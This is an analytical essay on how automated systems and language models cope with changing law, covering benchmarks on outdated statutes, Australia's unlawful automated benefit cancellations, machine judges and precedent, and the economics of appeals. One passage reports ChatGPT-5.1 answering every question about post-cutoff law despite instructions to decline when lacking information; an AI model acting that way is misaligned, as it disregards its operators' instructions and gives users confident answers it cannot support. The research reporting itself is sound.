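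## Do automated systems keep up when the law is changed?

A program that applies the law correctly when it is introduced can later break the law even if its code stays the same, because legislatures amend statutes and higher courts change how officials must read them. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) reports how often the law changes in Thailand. Parliament there has passed 1,031 Acts since 2002, and 55% of them amended or repealed an earlier one. Of 156,650 court decisions, half cite at least one provision that has changed since the ruling.

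### From an amendment to working code

Suppose Parliament raises the savings limit for the invented heating grant from £10,000 to £12,000 for applications made from 1 April.

Before an automated system can be updated, someone has to establish the text of the amended law. Amending Acts often consist of editing instructions, such as an order to replace one figure with another in section 4, and people have to merge these into the old text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models did this merging. They produced exactly the right text for half of the single amendments, but for only 21% of the chains in which one amendment followed another. Some of the mismatches may have been harmless, but if a program is based on the wrong text, careful coding won't fix the mistake.

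Next, officials have to interpret the change. This takes little work for a new figure but a lot for a court ruling that savings set aside for a funeral don't count. Officials have to decide whether the money must be in a separate account and what proof to ask for. The application form also has to change before new code can apply the ruling, because the old form recorded only total savings.

When a law raises a limit from 10,000 to 12,000, a programmer can change the number in seconds. But the program must still apply the old limit to people who applied before the change, even if a tribunal hears their appeals after it, so it needs both versions of the rule and a way to choose between them. Dates cause errors even when the law hasn't changed. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) describes how, from 2004 to 2020, Australia's benefits agency misallocated some people's earnings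 when a fortnight's pay fell across two benefit periods, and nobody noticed that this conflicted with the law.

Testing is difficult because somebody has to know the right answers. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) describes using language models to write code for American tax brackets, deductions and credits. The models produced ten candidate programs, and a key difficulty was ranking them by how well they implemented the law. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) uses metamorphic testing, which compares the results of related cases. If two applicants differ only in their savings, for example, a program shouldn't pay the richer one and refuse the poorer one. This method can find some errors even when nobody knows the right answer for each case. But a program that still used the £10,000 limit would pass, because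 it wouldn't favour richer applicants over poorer ones.

The agency may release the new code too late. If the code goes live on 20 April, the agency will have applied the old limit to 19 days of applications and will have to find the people it wrongly refused.

### Australia changes "must" to "may"

In an Australian case, the process failed at interpretation, so nobody wrote any new code. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examines a system that penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or don't apply for enough jobs. The system started in July 2018 and applies to a payment that is below the poverty line even before any penalty. People who repeatedly fail to meet their obligations enter a "penalty zone", where the first further failure costs them a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, they lose the payment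 altogether and must wait four weeks before applying again.

An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, first checked whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none and recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment at once. This was consistent with the original statute, under which the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment in such cases.

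An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may", so officials now had to consider whether cancelling a payment was appropriate, even when the person had no reasonable excuse. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. But the software kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure, and officials did not consider whether cancellation was appropriate.

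The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was responsible for the policy, had asked for the amendment but believed it would only support existing practice. It told the Ombudsman there were "no changes to practice or processes envisaged or made". Its policy team assumed its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the new wording. In April 2021 Services Australia had asked what removing "must" would mean and described a meeting on the subject as "critically important". DEWR replied that processes would stay the same, and the investigators found no record of further questions.

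Later checks missed the problem because they relied on the same assumption. DEWR tested whether the software followed the department's business rules, but could not show that it had tested those rules against the statute. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions without a legal basis, but the agency believed these decisions had one.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July without announcing it publicly. By then 964 people had lost their payments. Another 45 people later lost theirs wrongly under a separate provision that DEWR did not suspend until 24 September.

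In August 2025 the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. The 2022 Act had also required DEWR to issue a set of digital protections for job seekers, but DEWR had not done so more than three years later. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the whole system in June 2025 and could not give an assurance that the system's decisions were sound. It examined a fault that started a 28-day deadline too early, which Carney says put an estimated 310,000 people at risk of cancellation. DEWR accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations and began reviewing the cancellations and paying compensation. Its plan for 2026, in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, includes removing automated decision-making where the law requires.

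The software was only partly to blame. Officials working on paper would probably have made the same mistake, since nobody had told them about their new discretion. But the software made the mistake harder to notice. Once an official recorded that there was no excuse, the software cancelled the payment automatically. If she had needed to tick a box marked "cancel payment", she might at some point have asked whether she was obliged to tick it.

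The change from "must" to "may" was also much harder to program than a new savings limit. A programmer can't turn "may" into a condition unless somebody decides which circumstances count, and Parliament had left that to the official handling the case. The simplest lawful update would have been to make the program stop at that point until the official decided.

### Models trained on the old law

A learned system has no line of code that contains the savings limit. If developers fitted a model to 50,000 old heating-grant applications, those records include people whom officials correctly refused because they had £11,000. Those people would qualify under the new limit, but a model trained on the old decisions would learn to refuse them. Developers would have to relabel the records by hand or wait for officials to decide enough new cases, so people have to apply the new law before the model can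 learn it.

Language models can process the text of a new statute, but their training data may not include it. Developers train a model on text collected up to a certain date, the training cut-off, and what the model has learned stays fixed until they train it again. Even a change made before the cut-off may have little influence if most of the training text describes the older rule. The opposite mistake also occurs. Courts often have to apply old law to old events, but a model may apply the current version.

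Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested for both mistakes with 312 questions on German law. In one question, a tenant objects by email to an eviction notice in February 2025. The objection is valid because German law stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January 2025. In another, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful then, but would have been lawful after the law changed in August 2017.

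The models answered from memory, with a web search, or with a database that supplied only provisions in force on the relevant date. The table gives the share of questions on which they reached the right result. The ranges span the results from two ways of searching the database, and the last three rows cover questions that depended on a single provision.

| Model | Law that applies | Memory | Web search | Dated database |
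|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Amended after cut-off | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Amended after cut-off | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older version | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer any of the 115 questions about laws passed after the models were trained, although its instructions told it to do so if it lacked information. This is more worrying than its not knowing those laws, which is to be expected. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times. The 40% for ChatGPT-5.1 also overstates how well it did, because many questions had a yes-or-no answer and none of its answers earned full marks for legal reasoning. Even with the dated database, only about half of the two models' answers earned full marks for reasoning.

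Newer models have the same difficulty when they rely on memory. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 61%, and GPT-5.4 scored 60%. When the question named a version and asked whether it was in force, Gemini's score rose to 93%. A court could avoid most of this problem by using a database to select the version, as in the German experiment.

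The Thai researchers tested how giving a model the wrong version of a law affects its answers. They gave 13 models with downloadable weights the provisions that a court had relied on, either as they stood at the time of the decision or as they stand now. A panel of AI judges marked the answers out of ten by the standards of the Thai bar exam. Using the current text lowered scores by an average of 0.25 points where the provision had been amended and 0.79 where it had been repealed. Scores did not fall where an amendment had changed only the wording.

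These averages are small partly because several of the models were too weak to make much use of either text. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, lost 1.35 points with the repealed law. The wrong text mostly damaged the reasoning and changed the final result much less often. A losing party would still find the error hard to notice, because an amended section usually keeps its number. In Québec and South Africa, people suspected AI because the cited cases did not exist, but here the citation would be genuine.

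The same benchmark ranks 33 models, including some released this autumn, on how well they find and apply the law in force at the time. The best scored 7.78, where a 7 or 8 means a correct result with good reasoning. But the search tool removed all versions of the law from other dates, so the ranking doesn't show whether a model would have picked the right version itself. Leaving old versions in the database is risky, since *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites research in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers.

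### Has a court overruled this case?

Overruled precedents can be harder to detect than changes to statutes, which come with dates, because a court may announce that it is overruling a case in the middle of a very long opinion. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) collected 236 instances of the US Supreme Court overruling precedent, gave five models the full text of each later opinion and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all of them in 73% of instances and GPT-5 in 71%. The other three models did so in between 1% and 33%.

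The researchers then named the overruled case and asked the models to confirm the overruling. GPT-5 did so 75% of the time and wrongly denied it in 55 instances. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed only 42%, but mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times, which is a safer mistake in court than a wrong denial. GPT-5 also did much better on recent overrulings, identifying 82% of those since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882.

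All five models are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. A court could also look up overruled cases in a list, and the researchers took theirs from an existing one. They deliberately left out the harder task of judging how much of a precedent remains after courts narrow or discredit it without overruling it. Courts often do this, and lawyers can then disagree for years about what remains, so a list can't settle the question for a machine.

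### Updating everyone at once

Defenders of automation can reply that software is much easier to correct than people. If Parliament changes the savings limit, an agency can install the new figure everywhere overnight. Training 5,000 officials takes months, and some will go on using the old limit from habit. Language models that look up the law also have this advantage. Prior and colleagues describe a tool for searching American statutes that people can keep current by updating its collection of laws, without retraining the model.

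This is a strong argument for changes that are clear and easy to code, such as new tax rates. A single update also treats applicants in different towns alike, whereas retrained officials will adopt the new rule at different times. In the Australian case, though, installing an update faster would have saved very little time, because it took 17 months for anyone to notice the problem and almost ten more for DEWR to stop the cancellations.

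An update can also spread a new mistake as quickly as it corrects an old one. DEWR had released fixes for two errors that kept people in the penalty zone too long. In February 2024 it discovered that those fixes had caused a third error, which had imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people. When officials learn a new rule at different speeds, their decisions conflict for a while. This is unfair, but the conflict may lead somebody to check the law. An update that causes the same mistake in every office on the same day produces no such conflict.

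### Rules recalculated for each person

Law could also change too easily. In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) consider what would happen if governments replaced general rules with microdirectives, the personal instructions that Casey and Niblett imagined. A phone app, which Endicott and Yeung call a "legal satnav", could tell each person what the law required of her at that moment. They accept that this might be clearer than a general rule, because she would not have to work out how the rule applied to her. But they think it would end law, which in their view governs through general, stable rules that people can know in advance.

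An instruction that is clear today can still be useless for planning. Suppose a woman with £13,000 in savings is deciding in May whether to spend £2,000 on a new boiler. Under a fixed limit of £12,000, she knows the purchase would let her qualify for the heating grant in November. If a model recalculates every household's limit from the latest data, the app can show her only her limit for May. It could add a forecast for November, but the forecast would not bind the government.

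Endicott and Yeung's main objection, which would apply even if the forecasts were perfect, is that people need the power to arrange important parts of their lives by their own actions. The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz have proposed that when someone dies without a will, software could infer from her data who she would have wanted to inherit. Endicott and Yeung reply that the law gives effect to a will because it is something a person does, and not just evidence of what she would like. If a machine correctly predicts that you would want to give your uncle a present and sends him one, he has no reason to thank you.

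Endicott and Yeung make a parallel argument about governments. A parliament that sets the voting age at 18 can give its reasons and answer for them. If a model assessed each citizen's maturity instead, parliament could defend its decision to use the model but would be much less responsible for who got to vote. A single age is a crude measure of maturity, but it treats adults as equal members of the community, and Endicott and Yeung think that matters more than precision.

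They don't object to all personalised rules. They would let a computer control traffic lights, and perhaps replace the fixed alcohol limit for drivers with a direct assessment of how safely each person is driving. A rule can still be general if it produces a different result for each person. Income tax does this, but everyone can look up the same rates, which usually stay the same for a year. A government could likewise publish a personalised formula and change it only once a year. People could then plan around it, provided they could understand it, but the government would have to accept some outdated results until the next revision.

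## Can the law still develop if machines decide the cases?

Judges, like legislatures, change the law. In England, the United States and other common law countries, they built much of the law on contracts and accidents case by case, and judges everywhere help to settle what statutes mean. A court that handed its cases to machines would also hand over some of this work, even if nobody intended this.

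### How judges change a rule

New York's law on dangerous products shows most of the ways judges can change a rule. In the nineteenth century, a person injured by a badly made product could usually sue only whoever had sold it to her. In 1852 the state's highest court made an exception for a woman who fell ill after taking belladonna, a poison, from a jar labelled dandelion extract. Her husband had bought it from a local druggist, but the court let her sue the dealer who had mislabelled it, because his mistake had put lives in danger.

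In 1873 a man whose property had been damaged by an exploding boiler tried to use this precedent against the manufacturer. The court distinguished it, meaning that it found a difference that made the precedent inapplicable. Poison is dangerous by nature, and in the court's view a boiler was not. Later judges extended the exception to a badly built scaffold in 1882 and an exploding coffee urn in 1909. In 1916, in a case about a car with a defective wheel, Judge Benjamin Cardozo extended the exception to anything likely to endanger people if carelessly made. That covered so many products that little remained of the old rule.

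A judge who disagrees with the majority can write a dissent. It has no legal force, but later judges may adopt its reasoning. In 1951 the English judge Alfred Denning argued in a dissent that accountants should be liable to an investor who had relied on their careless figures. Twelve years later the country's highest court approved his view.

Courts can also overrule or openly reject an earlier ruling. In 2013 the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia cleared Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, because prosecutors had not proved that his help to Bosnian Serb forces was "specifically directed" at their crimes. The next year, the tribunal's appeal judges held that prosecutors did not need to prove this.

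Most changes are less dramatic. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, notes that a series of cases can transform the law even if none of them seems important at the time. Logic alone does not determine these changes, since Cardozo and the judges in the boiler case reached different conclusions from the same precedent. Norum, in *Changing All the Time*, quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who said in 1881 that the life of the law had been experience rather than logic. By experience he meant things like moral and political theories, ideas about good policy, and even judges' prejudices.

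### What a machine learns from old rulings

People need the law to be stable enough to plan around, but they also need it to cope with things nobody foresaw. Michaels (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Legal Change, and Separation of Powers*, argues that judges have to balance respect for precedent against adaptation, and that machines may not be able to do this. He thinks advocates of machine judges overlook how much judges shape the law. He focuses mainly on the American federal courts, and also fears that fewer people would pay attention to the law if machines replaced the judges there.

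The way learned systems are trained gives his argument some support. Suppose someone in 1915 had trained a model on New York's product cases. Training would have favoured the version that best matched the past results. A version that applied Cardozo's broad principle would have got the boiler case wrong, along with many others in which the injured person had lost. The model might still have ruled for the car's owner if it rated the car as more similar to a coffee urn than to a boiler, but its training would not have rewarded it for replacing the rule.

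Michaels wrote too early to consider language models, and this argument applies less well to them. They are trained on dissents, critical articles and philosophy as well as rulings, so a model can write an opinion that rejects a precedent if someone asks it to. The important questions are how it decides without such a request and whether anyone can instruct it well on when to depart from the rules.

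### How a rule gets locked in

Crootof fears that the law could stagnate even if human judges stayed and merely worked with machines. She calls this danger technological-legal lock-in, and it begins when people translate a rule into a program. Suppose a tribunal starts to use software for heating-grant cases, and the programmers count money set aside for a funeral as savings. Before, this was one reading of the statute that the next judge could have rejected, but now the software applies it to everyone.

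The program then becomes hard to change for reasons unrelated to the rule's merits. Staff have learned to work with it, other systems depend on it, and groups that benefit from it lobby to keep it. Crootof thinks this could make code as difficult to change as written law. What she calls a "technological deep state" might block a newly elected government's policies.

People may also fail to notice that a rule exists to be changed. Crootof compares code to the highways, railway lines and zoning rules that American communities used after 1948 to keep black and white residents apart. Many people now describe the resulting segregation as a matter of choice, because no visible law requires it. Likewise, an applicant whose form has no box for funeral savings may never realise that somebody decided those savings should count.

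As society changes, human judges have new experiences, and when they retire, younger people with different views replace them. A machine-learning system stays the same until someone pays to retrain it. Crootof gives the example of an Amazon program for screening job applicants, which marked women down because it had learned from the company's past hiring.

Giving a judge the power to override the program may not be a sufficient safeguard, because such systems are partly meant to limit human discretion to exceptional cases, and when attitudes change, the ordinary cases start to look unfair. American federal law, for example, long punished crack cocaine far more harshly than powder cocaine. A judge who thought this unjust would have had to override a sentencing program in every crack case.

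Judges may also stop wanting to override the program. They may trust it too much, or get out of practice at deciding without it, as some pilots lost navigation skills after planes got autopilots. A judge who rejects the program's advice can face criticism that she would avoid by following it. After enough years, she may see the program's way of dividing up a case as the only natural one.

Crootof accepts that lock-in can be useful, since a society might want to make some protections hard to remove, as constitutions do. But someone has to choose what to lock in. If a software company chooses, it may put its profits first, and if today's legislature chooses, it restricts voters not yet born.

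Crootof describes how lock-in could happen but doesn't identify a court where it has. The Australian benefit cancellations support her point about hidden rules, because for 17 months nobody noticed that the software still followed the old "must". They don't show that code is hard to change, since the main obstacle to fixing the software was that officials had misunderstood the law.

Language models also weaken the first step. A court can give a model the text of a new ruling without reprogramming anything, and developers now release new models every few months. Volokh proposed replacing machine judges every three years to keep up with changing attitudes. This would help only if newer models were at least as likely as older ones to question a rule, and the experiments described below suggest they may be less likely to do so.

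### A drift towards what machines do well

In a 2019 article that Crootof draws on, the legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman argue that machines could also change what people want from courts. They contrast equitable justice, which values discretion and mercy, with codified justice, which values standard rules and consistent results. Machines are better suited to codified justice, so courts will adopt them first where it already prevails. The machines' success there will make human judges look erratic, and companies that sell the systems will have an incentive to emphasise this. As people come to expect uniform results, judges will use their discretion less often, and the job may attract fewer people who want to exercise discretion.

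In this way, the law could change a great deal while losing some of its ability to develop. A legislature that gave heating grants to people "in reasonable need" might replace the phrase with an income limit because a program can apply a limit more easily. Judges would then have no reason to ask what need means in a colder winter or a worse housing market.

The trend towards codified justice is older than machine judges, and courts have sometimes reversed it. In 1987 the United States introduced sentencing guidelines that tied federal judges to a table of offences and criminal records. Many judges hated them, and in 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory. The trend is therefore not inevitable, but this reversal depended on judges who remembered a different way of sentencing and a higher court that would listen to them.

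### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2026, first posted in January 2025), Posner and Saran tested how a language model weighs precedent against other considerations. They repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 American federal judges. Each judge had to decide an appeal in a lightly altered version of the Perišić case, in which a lower court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes.

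The experiment varied the precedent and how much sympathy the defendant deserved. Some judges received a ruling that supported the conviction because it did not require help to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Others received an earlier ruling that did require this and so favoured reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the war's violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His behaviour after the war had no obvious bearing on whether he had aided the crimes.

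Two precedents and two defendants make four versions of the case, a 2 × 2 design. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times with GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report. It includes results for 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn had also tested.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | GPT-4o | Students |
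|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 100% | 91% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 80% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 72% | 61% |

The precedent clearly affected GPT-4o's decisions. It upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76% when it didn't. The defendant's character had no statistically significant effect. The judges instead responded to the defendant's character, upholding the conviction 93% of the time when the defendant was unsympathetic and 56% when the defendant was sympathetic. They were also more likely to uphold it when the precedent pointed towards reversal, which is probably a fluke of the small sample. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

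GPT-4o often departed from the precedent, upholding about three quarters of the convictions that should have been reversed under it. Posner and Saran suspect that it had learned from its training texts that appeal courts usually uphold the decision below. The precedent was also only persuasive, so the judges were free to reject it. They had just an hour, which may be why three of the 31 wrote reasons that contradicted their decision.

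### A car crash in Kansas or Nebraska

American judges rarely hear war crimes appeals, so in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) Posner and Saran repeated a car crash experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. In the case, a passenger's pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life were valued at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover the full amount, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

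Half of the versions were set in a Wyoming court, which had a firm rule to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The others were set in South Dakota, which had a vaguer standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Its courts had usually taken this to mean the state where both parties lived. The versions also varied in where the crash happened and which party deserved more sympathy.

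The judges followed the law 52% of the time, by the experiment's definition of the right answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each followed it in all 200 runs, GPT-4o in 90%, and two other older models in only 50%. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges this time, but they seem to have disliked the cap, applying it in 31% of cases although the law required it in 46%. They avoided it more under the vague standard than under the firm rule. Some older models did the same, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not.

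The paper's main addition to the earlier one is a comparison between generations of models, in which the newest models tested were the strictest. Replacing a machine judge with a newer model every few years would therefore not necessarily make its decisions more flexible.

The perfect score is less impressive under the South Dakota standard. Posner and Saran doubt that it has only one correct answer, because the standard lets judges weigh several connections to each state. One judge chose Kansas law because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment had all happened there, which seems reasonable. GPT-5 applied the law of the parties' home state in all 100 South Dakota runs. A hundred human judges would probably have disagreed with one another, and a higher court could then have compared their reasons and made the standard clearer.

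In one opinion, GPT-5 distinguished a precedent, dismissing a Hawaii ruling cited by the defendant as "distinguishable and not controlling". This shows that a model can follow the law strictly and still use one of the methods by which judges develop it. However, one side's written argument had already explained how to distinguish the ruling, and GPT-5 might not have found the distinction without it.

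### Better judging or worse?

Legal scholars call the models' approach formalism. Formalists think judges should apply the law as it stands and leave changes to the legislature, so they would conclude from the experiments that machines judge better than people. Legal realists hold that morality, policy and personal experience influence judges, and many of them think this is often good. When a rule produces an absurd or cruel result, a judge who bends it spares the parties that result and helps maintain public confidence in the courts. On this view, never bending a rule makes a machine a worse judge, even if it earns a perfect score for applying the law.

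Posner and Saran lean towards the realist reading of the war crimes experiment. They point out that GPT-4o decided much as the law students did, so anyone who considers it better than the judges should also prefer students to judges. This argument isn't strong, because students could be better at following a precedent in a one-hour exercise and still be worse at running a trial or judging whether a witness is lying. A realist would also have to explain why a commander's regret after a war should affect whether he aided crimes during it.

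The realists have a stronger argument in the car crash case. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. Courts in other states have also struck down such caps. Some decisions the experiment counted as errors may therefore have reflected a view of justice that the law later adopted.

But a judge who quietly avoids a cap leaves it in place. Other judges can follow or criticise only the reasons she writes down, and most of the opinions in the experiment did not mention what the cap would do to the victim. The cap ended because a court openly declared it unlawful. The experiments measured how often judges departed from the law, but the law develops mostly through departures that judges admit to and explain.

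### Telling a machine to depart from the rules

A court could instruct the machine to be less strict, but this may not change its decisions. Posner and Saran tried it with GPT-4o in the version of the war crimes case with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for upholding his conviction. They gave the model a famous article in which five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about a murder case. It predicted that two of them would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. But when they told the model to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time, though as a realist it added policy arguments for doing so.

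*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compares three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The human participants balanced law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice.

Those models are now old, and newer ones seem much better at this balance. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment, a rigid one that ignored the circumstances, and one with no proper legal basis. When GPT-5.6 decided the cases itself, its outcome was closest to the real court's in 120 of 128 cases and to the rigid judgment's in seven of the other eight.

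This shows that a recent model can weigh circumstances much as courts now do. It doesn't show that the model would identify when courts should change their approach, because the test counts any departure from the real judgment as an error, and a similar test based on the boiler case would have marked Cardozo wrong.

Even if a model could depart from precedent wisely, someone would have to tell it how readily to do so. That person would become a kind of legislator, because an instruction to a machine that decides every case changes the law everywhere at once, without a hearing or a published ruling. A human judge who rejects a rule affects only one case at first, and other judges can refuse to follow her.

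Choosing the model can have a similar effect. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test of five models on the classic question of whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The models were advising a party, not judging a case, but a court that used GPT-5 might end up with different contract law from one that used Claude Opus 4.1. A related article in Lawfare argues that AI cannot remove the need for human judgement in constitutional cases.

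A court could have its software write the best dissent for the losing side in every case and publish it next to the ruling, at almost no cost. But Denning's dissent mattered partly because an experienced judge had put his name to it. Automatic dissents might give lawyers useful arguments, but they would not show which rules had begun to trouble the people who apply them.

### Leaving reform to the legislature

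A formalist may say that none of this matters, because elected legislatures, not judges, should change the law. Legislatures do have advantages. They can hear from everyone a rule affects, and they usually change it for the future only, whereas a new judicial ruling can unexpectedly harm people who relied on the old one.

If courts stopped developing the law, legislatures would have a lot more work. The funeral savings question might affect a few hundred people a year, so a parliament is unlikely to find time for it. Norum calls the American legislature slothful and doubts that it will keep up with new technology. Legislatures may also not want to help people with little political influence. Connecticut's ban on contraceptives lasted 86 years, until a court ended it.

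Judges also develop the law in countries that rely on legal codes. France's civil code of 1804 dealt with most harm between strangers in five short articles. In 1896 the country's highest civil court used a phrase in one of them to hold a tugboat owner liable for a boiler explosion, although nobody had proved that he was at fault. Judges later applied the same phrase to motor accidents, which the legislators of 1804 could hardly have foreseen. If a machine had applied only the settled meaning of the code, these changes would have required new legislation.

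### Keeping people at the top

The law may still be able to develop if human judges keep only the highest courts. Machines could apply the settled law to routine cases, and people could change it when they saw from a case that it needed changing. Posner and Saran imagine something similar for small disputes, with human judges reviewing the machines' decisions.

Lower courts that follow precedent can still help to change it. In 1951 three federal judges in Kansas heard a challenge to segregated schools in Topeka. They found that segregation harmed black children, but ruled against the families because they felt bound by Supreme Court precedent. In 1954, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court quoted their finding when it declared school segregation unconstitutional. Machines that followed precedent in the lower courts would therefore not by themselves prevent reform.

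But the top court needed several things from the lower courts that a machine might not supply, including a finding about harm. A program built to apply the old precedent would have compared the schools' buildings, teachers and textbooks, since the precedent required equal facilities. Nothing in the precedent would have led it to examine how separation affected the children.

D'Amato's computer would send a case up only if its score was close to zero, meaning that existing law hardly favoured either side. That would catch new and uncertain questions, but not rules that are clear but wrong. In 1951 the precedents on segregation strongly favoured the Topeka school board, so the computer would have ruled for the board without sending the case up.

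Disagreement between lower courts is another signal. The US Supreme Court often takes a case because regional appeal courts have read the same law differently. If one model decided every case in the lower courts, the Court would see no such conflict, even on a question as open as South Dakota's standard. Using several models would bring back some disagreement, but that disagreement might reflect how the companies trained them more than any real difficulty in the law.

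A top court could look for cases itself, for example by reviewing a random sample of the machines' decisions. This might uncover some outdated rules that D'Amato's threshold would miss. But in a sampled case, nobody may have gathered evidence against the rule or worked out what should replace it. In Topeka, the families and their lawyers did that work, and they carried on after they lost. A losing party who expects every machine below the top court to give the same answer may decide an appeal is not worth the money, and the human judges will never hear of the case.

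## How does automation change the decision to appeal?

Most people who appeal think that the decision against them was wrong and that challenging it is worth the trouble. Automation can change what they believe about the decision and how much trouble an appeal is, so it can change both how many people appeal and which people do.

Economists describe her choice with one inequality. She appeals if

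*p × V > c*

where *p* is the chance of reversal as she sees it, *V* is what a reversal would be worth to her, and *c* is the cost of appealing, including time and worry.

Suppose a benefits agency tells two people to repay £1,000 each, and an appeal costs £150. The first can see from the agency's calculation that it counted a month of her wages twice. She puts her chance of winning at only 60%, because tribunals make mistakes too. The second knows he owes the money and puts his chance at 5%. Before the cost of appealing, her expected gain is £600 and his is £50, so only she appeals.

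### Letting losers find the mistakes

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) uses this kind of self-selection to explain why legal systems have appeals. A state that wants fewer errors could spend more on every first decision, or it could let the losers, who often know whether the decision was wrong, pick out the cases to review. Suppose the agency sends out 1,100 of these demands and 100 are wrong. If only the wronged people appeal, the tribunal hears 100 cases instead of 1,100 and corrects 60 mistakes.

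This works only if the cost of appealing lies between the two expected gains, here £50 and £600. If appeals are so cheap that everybody brings one, the state can add a fee, as Shavell explained in his *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996). If they are so expensive that even wronged people give up, the state can subsidise them. But if two people expect the same gain, no fee or subsidy can get only one of them to appeal.

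In practice the sorting is imperfect. About three quarters of American appeals fail, according to *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010). Some of those appellants may have been right, since appeal courts often defer to the trial judge. But appellants don't pay the other side's costs or the court's, which encourages them to bring weak cases.

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that Shavell treated judges as automatons. If only wronged people appealed, a rational judge would infer from the appeal itself that the first decision was wrong, and would reverse it. Everyone else would then appeal, because they would be sure of winning, and appeals would no longer separate the wronged from the rest. Shavell replied that appeal judges should look only at what happened at the trial. The teachers of civil procedure he asked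 agreed that it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal itself as a reason. Schwartz doubted that a rational judge would keep to such a rule.

Most appeals fail, so a real judge who drew any conclusion from the existence of an appeal would probably draw the opposite of the one in the objection. A machine that hears appeals could do the same, as GPT-4o may have done in the war crimes experiment.

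### What the loser gives up

The basic inequality leaves out what a party already has when she decides whether to appeal. *The Economics of Appeals* (Hylton and Kim, 2026) includes this as the opportunity cost of the first judgment. In the paper's model, this makes civil plaintiffs reluctant to appeal, while civil defendants and people convicted of crimes lean towards appealing. For example, a tenant who has won £400 of her £800 deposit may not want to risk the £400. A landlord who can keep the money until the appeal is over has a reason to appeal even if he expects to lose.

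Someone who receives an automated debt notice is in a similar position to the landlord if the agency waits for the appeal before collecting. If software deducts the money from her next payment, she loses that advantage and may have to live on less until the appeal is decided.

Discounts for quick payment also discourage appeals. English councils usually halve a parking fine if the driver pays within 14 days. A driver with a £70 fine can pay £35 now, or go to a tribunal and pay either nothing or £70. The tribunal is free, but appealing is only worthwhile if she has a better than even chance of winning. A driver who thinks she has a 45% chance will pay, even if the fine was wrong.

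Hylton and Kim also emphasise the parties' beliefs about their prospects. If the parties are pessimistic enough, appeal courts will do little to correct errors or influence how judges behave.

### When losers can't tell whether they were wronged

Now suppose the £1,000 demand comes from a system that gives only the total. The woman whose wages the agency counted twice can no longer see the mistake, and the man who owes the money can no longer be sure that he does. If each knows only that 100 of the 1,100 demands are wrong, each should expect a weighted average of the two earlier chances:

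*(1/11 × 60%) + (10/11 × 5%) = 10%*

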